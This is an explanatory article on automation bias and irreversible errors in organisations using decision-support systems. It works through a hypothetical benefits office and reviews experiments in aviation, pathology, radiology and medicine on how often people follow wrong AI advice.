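# Automation bias and irreversible errors in organisations that use decision-support systems

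## Decision-support systems and the errors people make with them

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, ranking, forecast or summary to use in making a decision. Hospitals, banks, police forces, armies and welfare offices use such systems, which range from simple rule-based calculators to AI models that write prose. A diagnostic aid lists the likely causes of a patient's symptoms, and a doctor chooses among them. A fraud-detection system scores a card payment, and if the score is high, a bank employee decides whether to block the card. A chatbot drafts a report from a caseworker's notes, and the caseworker corrects the draft and signs it.

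In all of these, nothing happens until a person acts. A system that acts alone would block the card itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar distinction when deciding which clinical software to regulate as a medical device. Under its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program can fall outside those rules if, among other conditions, it is not intended to "replace or direct" a clinician's judgement and the clinician can independently review the basis of each recommendation. One of the FDA's examples is a program that drafts a report from a radiologist's findings. The radiologist should then review, revise and finalise the draft.

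In practice, it can be harder to tell whether a person or the system made a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a person who accepts an output mainly because a system produced it has, in effect, let the system decide. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that introduced a Harm Assessment Risk Tool in 2017. The tool sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, the habit of deferring to automated advice.

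Frequent agreement with a decision-support tool is weak evidence about whether officers rely on it too much, because officers who thought hard about every suspect would also often agree with a good tool. To find out, one has to look at the cases in which the tool was wrong.

### The six stages of a recommendation

In a hypothetical benefits office, a tool recommends stopping 1,000 payments each month. It is right in 950 cases, but in the other 50 the claimant is still entitled to the money. A clerk can accept a recommendation in a few seconds or check it properly by ringing the claimant, asking for payslips and rereading the rules. Proper checks cost £10 each and catch 80% of the wrong recommendations, which is 40 of the 50. The £10 is a verification cost, which is the monetary value of the time, effort and skill needed to find out whether a recommendation is right.

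Checking everything therefore costs £10,000 a month, or £250 for each wrong stop caught, and 10 wrong stops still get through. Checking nothing saves the £10,000 and lets all 50 through. (The example assumes that a proper check never overturns a correct recommendation, which is generous to the clerks.)

Each recommendation passes through six stages: data, tool, user, reviewer, action and feedback. Things can go wrong at every one of them.

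The *data* are the office's records of earnings, addresses and declared income. They may be out of date or belong to somebody else with the same name. They may also be accurate but describe the wrong thing. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, standardised pupils' grades with an algorithm based on the past performance of their schools, and about 40% of pupils received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS. The teachers' predictions were not necessarily right, but the algorithm used data about schools to decide the grades of individual pupils.

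A decision-support tool can give bad advice even when its data are good. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings calls decision algorithms brittle because their designers cannot allow for every condition, so some advice will be wrong or misleading. In a welfare office, the difficult cases include those where income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or where nobody has documented the claimant's hardship. A well-designed tool would pass such cases to a person, but the EDPS warns against assuming that this will happen, since a system may detect high uncertainty and still have no way to hand the case over.

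The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of leading AI systems as "jagged", meaning that the same system may excel at a hard task and fail at an easier one. This makes it difficult to judge their competence the way people ordinarily judge a colleague's. A colleague who can summarise housing law can normally also count the children in a household, but a clerk who assumes the same of a chatbot will check the wrong things.

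The *user* is the clerk, who can accept one of the 50 wrong recommendations or reject one of the 950 right ones. In *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, describes both as rigid attitudes, blind acceptance and rejection on principle, and observes that human intervention can make a system's results worse. In a negative consultation, a user changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after receiving advice. For example, the clerk reads the file and correctly concludes that the claimant is entitled, but changes her mind when she sees the recommendation.

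The *reviewer* is the supervisor who signs off the clerk's decisions. A reviewer may lack the power to change decisions, despite having the title. Ofqual's external advisory group, for example, could not alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. Other reviewers have the power but hesitate to use it because they fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. If the supervisor reads the same screen as the clerk, both can make the same mistake for the same reason, and a second signature then adds little protection. This is a correlated error, a mistake that many users or reviewers make because they rely on the same source. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (automated decision-making), published in 2026, accordingly treats the value of oversight as dependent on its design and practice, and asks for more formal and fail-safe review where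 the risk to people is high.

The *action* is stopping the payment. This stage includes the point of commitment, after which the office can no longer cancel the action without loss. That point need not be when the clerk clicks. If the next payment is due in ten days, the office has ten days to correct a mistake with almost no loss. The EDPS considers that oversight while a system is running can matter most, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. An office can lose that chance through a software setting. If payments stop whenever nobody objects within five days, the tool acts alone in every case that nobody opens.

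*Feedback* is whatever the office later learns about its decisions, and much of it comes from people who complain. Suppose the office doesn't check its decisions itself, and five of the 50 wrongly stopped claimants appeal while the other 45 give up. The office counts five errors in 1,000 and believes that its tool is right 99.5% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. If it then retrains the tool on its past decisions, it includes the 45 undetected errors as examples of correct stops.

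### Automation bias, omission and commission

The vocabulary for these failures comes mostly from aviation research of the 1990s. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, wrote about automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compares American military cadets with the general public, quotes an older wording from that research, "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and the rule here is that the computer is probably right. People form the habit of relying on this rule because it is often correct.

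*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, distinguishes two errors that result from automation bias. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. One of her experiments measured both errors. Eighty students worked through simulated flight tasks with 100 events to respond to, and 40 of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and a student who failed to respond had made an omission error. On another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and a student who followed it had made a commission error. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the other instruments were always accurate.

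The students who had the aid made many errors of both kinds, but they responded correctly to more of the 100 events than the students without it, 88.67 on average against 83.68. The participants were undergraduates and the task was artificial, so the figures should not be generalised far. Even so, a tool can improve average performance and also lead its users to make mistakes that people without it hardly ever make.

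In the benefits office, a clerk makes a commission error by stopping one of the 50 valid payments, and an omission error by overlooking an underpaid claimant because the tool raised no flag. The figure of 50 covers only wrong advice, so it does not show how many problems the tool failed to flag.

### Complacency

Complacency is checking a system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. People most often confuse it with automation bias, and the two overlap. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey noted that researchers had typically treated them separately, and proposed a single model for both. Their review found that complacency arises when people divide their attention among several tasks, that it affects both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it.

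The distinction is still useful, because complacency concerns how often a person checks and automation bias concerns what the person does with the evidence. A clerk who opens all 1,000 files but believes the tool over a payslip in front of her shows automation bias without complacency. If the tool makes 50 errors in every 1,000 files and people's rent depends on the decisions, a clerk who opens two files a month is complacent, even in a month when every recommendation happens to be right. Two files a month might be enough, however, if the tool almost never erred and the sums were small and easy for the office to repay.

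### Misuse, disuse and algorithm aversion

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the field's other main distinction, between misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which they say can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Neither term implies bad intent. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

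False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the problem being detected is. When almost every case is normal, even a small rate of false alarms among the normal cases can outnumber the true ones, and people stop paying attention to the alarms. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "automation abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can push users towards either misuse or disuse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also examines technical design and organisations alongside users.

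Algorithm aversion is narrower than disuse because it covers only the rejection of automated advice that is better than the alternative. This distinguishes it from ordinary scepticism. Suppose a benefits tool is wrong on 50 files in 1,000. A clerk who would be wrong on 100 of the same 1,000 shows algorithm aversion if she overrules the tool from her own reading. A colleague who would be wrong on only 20 is right to prefer her own judgement.

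Aversion is not simply the opposite of automation bias. According to Kahn and colleagues, strong bias rules out aversion, but a person without bias may also be free of aversion and just use the tool well. Even this may be too simple, because the same clerk could follow the tool on housing rules she barely knows and overrule it on earnings, where she thinks she knows better.

### Appropriate reliance and irreversible error

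Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Lee and See distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude and is easily confused with it. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence can all make people's reliance on a system differ from their trust in it. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

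Calibration alone is of limited use to the benefits office. A clerk who believes that the tool is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but if she therefore accepts every recommendation, she stops all 50 valid payments. She also needs to tell which recommendations deserve less trust. This ability is close to what Lee and See call resolution, which is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Without it, she has to pay £10 a file to find out, and even then she reaches the right decision on only 990 of 1,000 files.

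An irreversible error is a mistake whose effects cannot be undone, or can be undone only with far more money or effort than preventing it would have taken. A serious error is not necessarily irreversible, although the two are often confused. If an office wrongly stops a large payment but restores it before the claimant's rent is due, the error is serious but reversible. If the office misses a much smaller payment in a critical week, the claimant can lose her tenancy, and paying the arrears afterwards does not give her back the flat. The clerk may have made the same commission error on the same kind of evidence in both cases, and the same £10 check might have prevented either.

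## How a user comes to accept a wrong recommendation

In most cases, a clerk who stops a valid payment could have caught the mistake with a check that costs £10 and that she knows how to do. Psychologists attribute her skipping it mainly to where her attention goes, how much effort the check would take, and what she has learned from using the tool before.

### Attention and habit

Parasuraman and Manzey based the joint model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* on attention. A clerk with 1,000 recommendations to process also has a telephone to answer, new claims to handle and letters to write. Because the recommendations arrive finished whether or not she thinks about them, her attention moves to the letters, which she has to write herself. This can happen even if she has never consciously decided to trust the tool.

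The clerk then starts to check less. She rings fewer claimants and opens fewer payslips, and after a while she reads only the tool's summary. Most of the time nothing bad happens, because 95% of the recommendations are right. When one is wrong, the claimant may complain weeks later, or to somebody else, or not at all, so skipping a check feels the same to her whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Each time she uses the tool without incident, the next check becomes easier to skip. Noticing a mistake has the opposite effect, but she notices fewer mistakes as she checks less.

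This loop suggests why simple practice does not cure complacency. When a tool is mostly reliable, its users largely practise accepting its output without checking. The first weeks may matter most, since research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

### The flight-simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) evidently describes the same 80 students whose results Skitka reported to NASA. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Throughout each flight, they used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for their aircraft. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. For half the students, a corner of the screen showed messages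 from the automated aid.

Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The abstract of the 1999 paper states that the students without the aid outperformed those with it. In Skitka's NASA report, the students with the aid did better overall. Both statements can be true, because they depend on which events one counts:

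| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave correct advice | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave wrong advice | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the others. (Some of the figures for the two groups of six come from subtraction.) Whether that net gain is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are. Five extra correct button presses do not justify the added misses if one missed gauge can bring down an aircraft.

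On average, these students thought the aid was less reliable than it was. It announced 94% of events, and they guessed 81%. Their errors were instead correlated with a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. However, the students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have followed the aid first and only then concluded that it had been in charge.

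Telling people to check the aid's instructions did little to stop them following wrong ones. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka told one group that they could verify the instructions and another that they must. The first group followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions and the second 3.31, a difference too small to rule out chance. Adding the word "Verify" to each message had no effect either. A group that learned beforehand about omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 on average, but missed just as many unannounced events. That makes sense if attention is the problem, because students who know about commission errors can be suspicious of a message on the screen, but no message appears when the aid misses an event.

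Skitka distinguished two ways people make commission errors. They may act on the advice without looking at anything else, or they may look at the contrary evidence and give it too little weight. In a benefits office, putting the payslip next to the recommendation would help a clerk who never looks for it, but would do much less for one who reads it and assumes the computer must have information she doesn't.

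### The cost of finding out

The students in the simulator could check the aid by glancing at another part of the same screen. Most real checks take longer, including the £10 check in the benefits office.

Human-factors researchers had mostly linked automation bias to multitasking. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who study computing in health care, drew attention to verification as well. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) reports that Lyell and his colleagues noted that the bias also occurs when people have only one task. Competition for attention cannot fully explain those cases, and the difficulty of checking the output may also contribute. A doctor with plenty of time and only one prescription to write may still accept a wrong dose if checking it means comparing several test results with a long table of drug interactions.

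On this view, a user's reliance on a tool depends on how hard it is to check an answer compared with working it out from scratch. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws in software, summarises research on people which found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Suppose the benefits tool's explanation is "earnings above the limit in March, see payslip on page 4". The clerk can turn to page 4. If the explanation is "pattern resembles earlier overpayments", she would have to redo the whole case to test it, but it may still make her more confident because it sounds like a reason.

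The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes users more likely to accept wrong recommendations, although it leaves them less time to check. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied more on automation when hurried and others in which they relied less. In their own experiment with pathology experts, a time limit did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

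### Why steady accuracy makes errors harder to catch

A tool that is almost always right gives its users little reason to keep checking it. Lyell and Coiera's review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was "constantly highly accurate" than with automation whose accuracy varied between high and low.

The attention model offers an explanation. When accuracy varies, users run into bad patches that interrupt the habit of not checking, but steady accuracy provides no such interruption. Suppose a clerk in the benefits office properly checks 20 randomly chosen files a month. At the tool's present error rate, each check has a 4% chance of catching a mistake (0.05 × 0.8), so she has a 44% chance of finding nothing all month. If the tool's error rate fell to 1%, that chance would rise to 85%. She could easily go half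 a year without catching a mistake, and she would probably conclude that checking was a waste of time.

Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. They may be right, but the evidence they quote doesn't quite establish it. The comparison is between constantly accurate automation and automation whose accuracy varies. These differ in both average accuracy and steadiness, and either could explain the result. Separating the two explanations would require comparing two equally steady systems, one more accurate than the other.

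Users may miss a larger share of a more accurate tool's errors and still accept fewer wrong recommendations, because the tool makes fewer. The more accurate tool therefore doesn't necessarily do more harm, but its benefit may be smaller than its error rate suggests, because part of the improvement only makes up for checks that people no longer make.

### Cognitive surrender

In January 2026, Shaw and Nave, two researchers at the Wharton School, proposed the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. Their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, adds a System 3 to the familiar division of thought into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). System 3 is reasoning that happens outside the brain, in an AI system. Shaw and Nave contrast cognitive surrender with cognitive offloading,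 where a person hands over a particular task, such as a sum to a calculator, and goes on thinking about the problem.

The experiments tested the idea with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and another 238 had the option of consulting a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short rationale.

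People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% right when it was faulty, including puzzles on which they did not consult it. They were also more confident than those working alone (77.0% compared with 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

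The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. A better measure of the harm is the fall in accuracy, from 45.8% among people working alone to 31.5% when the chatbot was faulty, a difference of 14.3 percentage points. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was faulty. If the faulty answers affected only those who asked for them, they reduced the number of correct answers by about 27 per 100 consultations (14.3 / 0.528). That is still a large reduction for puzzles whose answers anyone can check with a little arithmetic.

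In a second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but the time limit did not reliably change how well they told good advice from bad. In a third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Because they received both the rewards and the feedback, it is unclear which caused the difference.

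Shaw and Nave argue that cognitive surrender is a broader concept than automation bias. In their account, automation bias concerns specific errors of omission and commission, while surrender is a disposition to stop deliberating altogether. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (a 2026 overview of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people) adopts the term for cases in which a system's output replaces the user's judgement instead of supporting it.

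But researchers in the 1990s had already defined automation bias as a replacement of vigilant information seeking, which is much the same as surrender. Shaw and Nave also mostly counted commission errors. They recorded whether people opened the chat, what they answered and how confident they felt, none of which shows directly that someone stopped thinking. A participant who read the chatbot's rationale, thought it over and found it convincing would look the same in the data as one who copied the answer. As Shaw and Nave say, surrender is not always a mistake, since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

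Cognitive surrender describes a situation that the older experiments did not examine. Skitka's simulator displayed the evidence against the aid on the screen, but participants in the puzzle experiments had to work out for themselves whether the chatbot was wrong, so anyone who accepted its answer before working on the problem had nothing to compare it with. The extra confidence matters too, because a clerk who feels surer after reading a wrong recommendation is less likely to ring the claimant. Cognitive surrender is best understood as an extreme form of automation bias that chatbots make easy, not as a separate kind of error. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the broader claim that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but three experiments with seven puzzles cannot show that.

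### When a check is worth its cost

Checking less may often be rational, although this section has so far treated skipping the check as a failing. Some arithmetic shows how far the argument for checking less holds.

A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. With the benefits office's figures for the cost of a check, the error rate and the catch rate, the break-even loss is:

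£10 / (0.05 × 0.8) = £250

If a wrong stop does more than £250 of damage, the office should check. If it does less, checking wastes money.

Now suppose the tool's error rate falls to 1%. The threshold becomes £10 / (0.01 × 0.8) = £1,250. If a wrong stop costs £600, checking no longer saves money, so the office stops checking and all 10 of the month's wrong recommendations go through. The same number got through with the old tool when the office checked every file, so claimants are no better off even though the tool makes one-fifth as many errors.

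The change saves the office £10,000 a month. The old arrangement cost £10,000 in checks plus £6,000 in losses from the 10 errors that remained, while the new one costs only £6,000 in losses. Keeping the checks would cost another £10,000 a month and prevent eight errors worth £4,800. Someone who cares only about the total should welcome the change. It would also be wrong to call the clerks complacent, because complacency means checking less than the tool's reliability and the stakes warrant.

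The objection is sound within limits, but it relies on numbers that the office may not have, such as the error rate and the 80% catch rate. An office that checks nothing won't notice if a change in the benefit rules pushes the error rate back up to 5%. The catch rate may fall when errors become rare, because people look less carefully for things they seldom find and may lose the skill to recognise them. If it fell to 50%, the threshold at a 1% error rate would rise to £2,000, and checking would look even less worthwhile.

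Losses can also differ widely between claimants. If a wrong stop would cost 900 of the 1,000 claimants £100 each and the other 100 claimants £5,000 each, the average loss would be £590, and a uniform policy with the better tool would be to check nobody. But checking only the 100 vulnerable claimants would cost £1,000 and prevent an expected £4,000 of losses. It is therefore often better to check fewer files and choose them more carefully.

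The most serious difficulty is that the person who decides whether to check often doesn't bear the loss. Suppose wrongly stopping a benefit costs the office £100 in paperwork and the claimant £2,000 in debts and rent arrears. The total of £2,100 is above both thresholds, so checking is worthwhile with either tool. An office that counts only its own £100 would not check even with the worse tool. The clerk may bear none of the £2,100, but checking takes up her working time and counts against her if her manager measures how many files she closes. Accepting the recommendation can therefore be rational for her. Participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment rejected twice as many wrong answers when they gained from being right and found out immediately whether they were, but a benefits clerk may have neither that incentive nor that feedback.

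## How often wrong AI advice is followed in experiments

Published rates of automation bias run from about 4% among West Point cadets to about 80% in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. These rates are not directly comparable, because the 4% is a share of all trials in which an AI gave advice, including those where it was right, while the 80% is a share of only the wrong answers that people chose to look up.

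### Four ways to count the same mistakes

Suppose a clerk in the benefits office writes down her own decision on each of the month's 1,000 files, then looks at the tool's recommendation and decides again. The tool is wrong on 50 files. On 40 of these she was right at first, and after seeing the recommendation she changes 20 of the 40 to a wrong stop. On the other 10 she had already made the same mistake as the tool, so she sees no reason to reconsider. A researcher could describe her in at least four ways:

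| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations among all decisions | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 30 / 50 | 60% |
| Correct first judgements given up after wrong advice | 20 / 40 | 50% |
| Fall in accuracy on files with wrong advice | 80% − 40% | 40 points |

All four figures describe the same clerk in the same month. If the tool were wrong on 500 files and her behaviour stayed the same, the first figure would rise tenfold to 20% and the other three would not change.

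In a 2012 review of automation bias in health care, Kate Goddard and two colleagues proposed counting negative consultations, in which a doctor changes a correct decision to an incorrect one after seeing the advice. Rosbach and colleagues, who use the same measure, report that earlier studies across several medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical systems raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26%. If that is a relative increase, a doctor who errs on 20 cases in 100 would err on about 25 after wrong advice.

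### Seven per cent and sixty points

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years in the field, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again with predictions from a working AI model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing.

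In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They changed from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. The study's automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 changes as a share of all 560 assisted estimates.

Switching to the AI's side of the 25% line therefore did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' estimates were more accurate on average when they had the AI. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results can hold because most changes in an estimate don't cross the line.

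For answers that are numbers, researchers can also measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. On a version of this measure that always stays between 0 and 1, the pathology experts averaged 0.51, so they moved about halfway towards the advice. Suppose the true figure is 20% and the AI predicts 40%. An expert who first thought 22% and moves halfway ends at 31%, which is a negative consultation and is included in the 7%. A colleague who first thought 5% and defers to the AI equally ends at 22.5%, which still counts as correct and so is not included.

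Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The finding that time pressure made mistakes larger but no more frequent is based on 19 negative consultations in 280 estimates under each condition. In those cases, the final estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such a wide spread among them, that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is firmer, since the average weight they gave its advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Even so, a countdown is an unusual way to simulate the pressure on pathologists, which usually comes from the number of cases waiting.

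A more basic problem is that no group of experts made both sets of estimates without the AI. Estimates of tumour cells are notoriously variable, so some experts would presumably have crossed the 25% threshold on a second look without it. The AI may therefore have had little to do with some of the 38 negative consultations.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects in a mammography experiment published in 2023, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to give the product credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion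 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, a fall of 60 percentage points. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, a fall of 37 percentage points.

Much of the gap between the radiologists' 60 points and the pathologists' 7% comes from different denominators rather than anything peculiar to radiologists. The 60 points cover only the images with wrong suggestions, which were 30% of the 40, while the 7% covers every assisted reading. Over all 40 images, the inexperienced group lost 18 correct grades per 100 readings (59.9 × 0.3) and the very experienced group lost 11. Most of the pathology experts were highly experienced, so 11 is the fairer figure to compare with the 7%, and the two are not very far apart. If the mammography suggestions had been wrong only 5% of the time, like the benefits tool's, the inexperienced radiologists would have lost about three correct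 grades per 100.

The comparison is still rough, partly because the 60 points are the difference between accuracy with good advice and accuracy with bad advice. If an inexperienced radiologist would have graded 65% of these images correctly alone (an invented figure), then 15 of the 60 points reflect the benefit of good advice and 45 reflect the harm from bad advice. The pathology study instead compares each expert's estimate after advice with her own unaided estimate.

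The pathologists also saw the AI's advice later than the radiologists did. They had already formed an opinion, and a mistake counted only if they changed that opinion after seeing the AI's prediction. The radiologists saw the suggestion together with the image, and it is much easier to agree with a suggestion when one has no answer yet than to give up an answer for it.

### What the experiment compares wrong advice with

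The same problem of comparison affects a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Between June and August 2025, they worked through six fictional cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers offered half of them the model's ordinary recommendations. For the other half, they inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that the first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

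The 14-point loss is an average across three cases with flawed advice and three with sound advice. If the errors did no harm outside their own cases, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors harmed only those participants, their loss on the flawed cases was around 40 points. These are rough estimates, but they suggest an effect closer to the radiologists' than the 14-point average does.

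However, every physician in the trial had access to AI. Physicians on their own might have scored 80%, in which case the flawed advice made them worse, or 73%, in which case it merely failed to help. The trial does show that physicians did worse with bad advice than with good advice, which means the advice influenced them. That was less certain here than in other experiments because consulting the model was optional. As Sánchez points out, the trial also had no untrained physicians, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect, but it can't show whether the training reduced it.

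According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the researchers designed their scoring rubric specifically to detect uncritical acceptance of false information. They scored the physicians' leading diagnosis separately, and that score averaged 90.5% with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These figures are average scores, not percentages of patients correctly diagnosed. In the trial's registration, as reproduced by MedPath, the best diagnosis earns 18 points, a clinically reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong diagnosis none. A physician who moved from the best diagnosis to a reasonable alternative would lose half the points, even though most colleagues would not call the change an error.

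In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. These misses were omission errors, which the other experiments in this section barely measure. Difficult images are unlikely to explain the drop, because the readers detected more of the same cancers unaided. However, the sample was very small, and the researchers had deliberately over-represented AI failures in the set.

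Some of what these experiments measure may have nothing to do with automation. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. The West Point cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1% of trials) as for an AI (6.5%). A benefits clerk who accepts a wrong recommendation from the tool might well have accepted it from a senior colleague. The tool still matters because it can give the same wrong advice in every office that uses it.

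### Who follows wrong advice, and which errors they catch

Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's, and gave them seven or ten seconds to look. After answering, a cadet might receive a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, with a reminder of their first answer, and could then change that answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under, with some university education.

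In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. These trials include the roughly half in which the AI was right, where participants could not show automation bias. For trials with wrong AI advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated switching rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

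The researchers suggest that military training and familiarity with AI may explain the gap between the cadets and the public. Timing may also have contributed, since the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Skill could be another factor. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is about chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answer. In the statistical model, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against this explanation, though five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill.

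*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who are paid by the task and had no stake in the result. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that resembled their work. Where experts on realistic tasks did show it, the evidence was much weaker. According to the survey, this is because many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

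Incentives can't be the whole explanation. The radiologists were experts doing a version of their own job. And Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a financial reward on 2,784 online workers and found that it made no meaningful difference. (The reward was 75 pence for the most accurate tenth, so it was hardly a fortune.)

Participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against the original tables. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures from company reports, but the researchers had written the suggestions. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. Participants judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every suggestion.

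Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the wrong figures that they had to apply the accounting rules to detect. This fits the earlier point about the effort of checking, because interpreting the rules is harder than comparing two numbers.

The missed 69% should not be attributed to deference, though. On another table, only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion, which they could verify only if they knew two different methods of counting emissions from electricity. People who accept wrong figures and reject right ones on the same sort of question probably don't understand the question. Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so they could not separate ignorance from automation bias.

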